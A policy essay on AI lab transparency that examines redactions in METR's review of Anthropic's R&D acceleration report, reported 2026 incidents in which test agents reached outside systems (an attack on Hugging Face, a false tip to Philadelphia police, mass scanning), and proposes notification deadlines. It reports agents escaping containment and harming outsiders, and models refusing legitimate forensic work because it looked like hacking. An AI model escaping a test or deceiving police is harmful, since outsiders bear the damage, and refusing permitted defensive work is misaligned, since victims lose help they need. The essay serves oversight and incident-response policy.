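Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions would protect Anthropic's business, but there is also a serious safety argument for them. If rivals copied Anthropic's methods, the whole field would speed up, which is the danger METR was studying. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information could help malicious users. The company gives evaluators deep access so that they can publish reasoned conclusions about things it will not publish itself.

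Anthropic might have shown METR much less without the right to redact. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, though he would have preferred fewer and regretted losing the analysis of what might slow progress down.

The objection to this kind of secrecy is that a company gains from it whether or not its stated reason is sound, and the public cannot check. Companies do not always need to redact this heavily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR stated that no redaction had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted one. But that study was about AI agents misbehaving inside companies, a subject that reveals less about how to build a better model.

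Anthropic's own report from August is harder to defend. In it, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

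The public sentence was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the doubt, which mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Disclosing that "it may be more than two" would not have helped a rival build anything.

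### Who should judge a redaction?

The company knows best what a passage would reveal, but it should not make the final decision on redactions. METR is a poor judge too, because it needs the company's permission for its next assessment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions even under the wider access it announced in October. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. That could work once, but a subpoena is slow and political, and members of Congress are not well placed to judge which technical details should stay secret.

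A standing government body such as CAISI would be better suited to review redactions, if a law gave it the power. The company would label each redaction as protecting against misuse or against competition. The agency would read the full text and, after hearing the company's objections, could order it to restore a passage. Concern about competitors would not justify withholding a passage from the agency, because its officials do not build models.

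Competitive redactions should also expire. If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, and most of its technical secrets will be of little use to a rival after a year. Twelve months would be a sensible default. Redactions that protect against misuse should last until the danger has passed, as IBBIS allows.

Thieves can also target outside readers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Officials should therefore read the most dangerous material at the company and take no copy.

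### How long the victims waited

Some information belongs first to the people an AI agent has harmed. In 2026 they often waited a long time for it.

| | First known act against outsiders | Tester noticed | Victims learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 9 | July 19 to 20 | Hugging Face found the attack itself | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
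| Anthropic's first three incidents | April | From July 23 | July 27, for the two organisations it reached | By the end of July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Within about two months | About two months after the tip | October |

In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic may have been right that the damage was minimal, but a false murder tip can waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and only the police could find out whether this one had.

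Hugging Face's response to the attack was harder because it didn't know whose agents were responsible or what they had done. It went to law enforcement before anyone outside OpenAI could tell whose agents they were, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Its staff had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions the agents had taken. Anthropic's models refused to help with much of this work because it looked like hacking, so the staff switched to an open-weight Chinese model. OpenAI's logs would have saved them some of that effort.

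Other victims may have waited longer than Hugging Face to be told. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on July 28, eight days after its staff had connected the alert to Hugging Face, OpenAI counted four compromised accounts on four services and said it would notify the services' owners directly. The article also shows how a company can handle an unrepaired flaw. OpenAI's agents had got online through a previously unknown weakness in Artifactory, a JFrog product. OpenAI reported the weakness to JFrog and named the product publicly a week after its first statement. JFrog confirmed that it had fixed the problem.

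Once testers knew what had happened, they disclosed it fairly quickly. OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, and Anthropic notified organisations four days after starting its review. Nearly all the delay came before that, when nobody was checking. Reporting deadlines in the state laws and the EU's code run from when a company discovers an incident or its model's role in it, so they limit only the time between discovery and disclosure, which was already short.

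### A rule for notification

A useful rule must therefore require companies to look. The 2026 cases suggest these limits:

1. Within seven days of a test run, the tester checks its outgoing connections for contact with real systems.
2. Within 24 hours of having good reason to think an agent entered, changed or took something from an outside system, or submitted something to it, the tester tells the owner.
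3. Within 72 hours, it tells the government, even if the agent got out but harmed nobody.
4. Within 14 days of the first notice to a victim, it tells the public.

Seven days is feasible for the check, since Anthropic started contacting victims within four days after a far larger search. The check should use network records that the model cannot edit. A day is enough to notify a victim, since the notice can be incomplete. It should state when the agent was active, which accounts or data it touched and what it may have left behind, and the tester should supply the relevant logs. The 72-hour limit matches those in New York and Illinois but would also cover near misses. Two weeks is generous for a public account, since OpenAI and Anthropic each published one in about a week.

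A victim would wait at most eight days. The Philadelphia police waited about two months, and Anthropic's earliest victim in the first group waited about three. Hugging Face would have gained little, because helping a victim like that requires live monitoring. A check of the first day's activity would have been due by July 16 and a notice by July 17, a day after Hugging Face had itself announced the attack.

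The duty to notify should depend on what the agent did, not on the tester's guess about the harm. It should also exclude minor actions such as scans. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets, and warning them all would have alarmed many people who had nothing to fix. The tester could report the number of targets scanned to the government and write only to those whose systems the agent entered or used.

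Lawyers may object to early notice because it might give a victim evidence for a lawsuit. A company that fears this will be tempted to wait until it is certain. A law could stop courts from treating the notice as an admission of fault, while keeping the company liable for the damage and penalizing it for telling the victim late.

Public statements about an incident also help people whom that incident did not affect. If OpenAI had not spoken publicly in July, Anthropic might not have searched its own records, and Anthropic's victims might still not know they had been affected.

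### Who should get what

| | Public | Other labs | Governments | Affected parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Results** | Scores, safeguards in force and the conclusion, so that people can check the company's claims | The same, on shared tests, so that they can compare models | Everything, including redacted evidence, because the public cannot see it | For the maker of a defence that failed, the full finding before publication, so that it can repair the defence |
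| **Methods** | An outline, to show that the test was serious without giving instructions | Containment and monitoring in full, because escapes endanger everyone, but dangerous training only in outline | Everything, read at the company to limit leaks | Whatever they need to fix a weakness |
| **Materials** | A description and a harmless example, because nobody can recall a published file | Dangerous test sets only through a vetted gate, and no weights trained for serious harm | Supervised access, since inspectors rarely need a copy | Samples needed to repair a defence, under an agreement |
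| **Incidents** | An account within 14 days, without unrepaired flaws or the names of victims who object | Warning signs at once, so that they can search their own records | A report within 72 hours, including near misses, to reveal patterns across companies | Notice within 24 hours, with logs, because they have to limit the damage |
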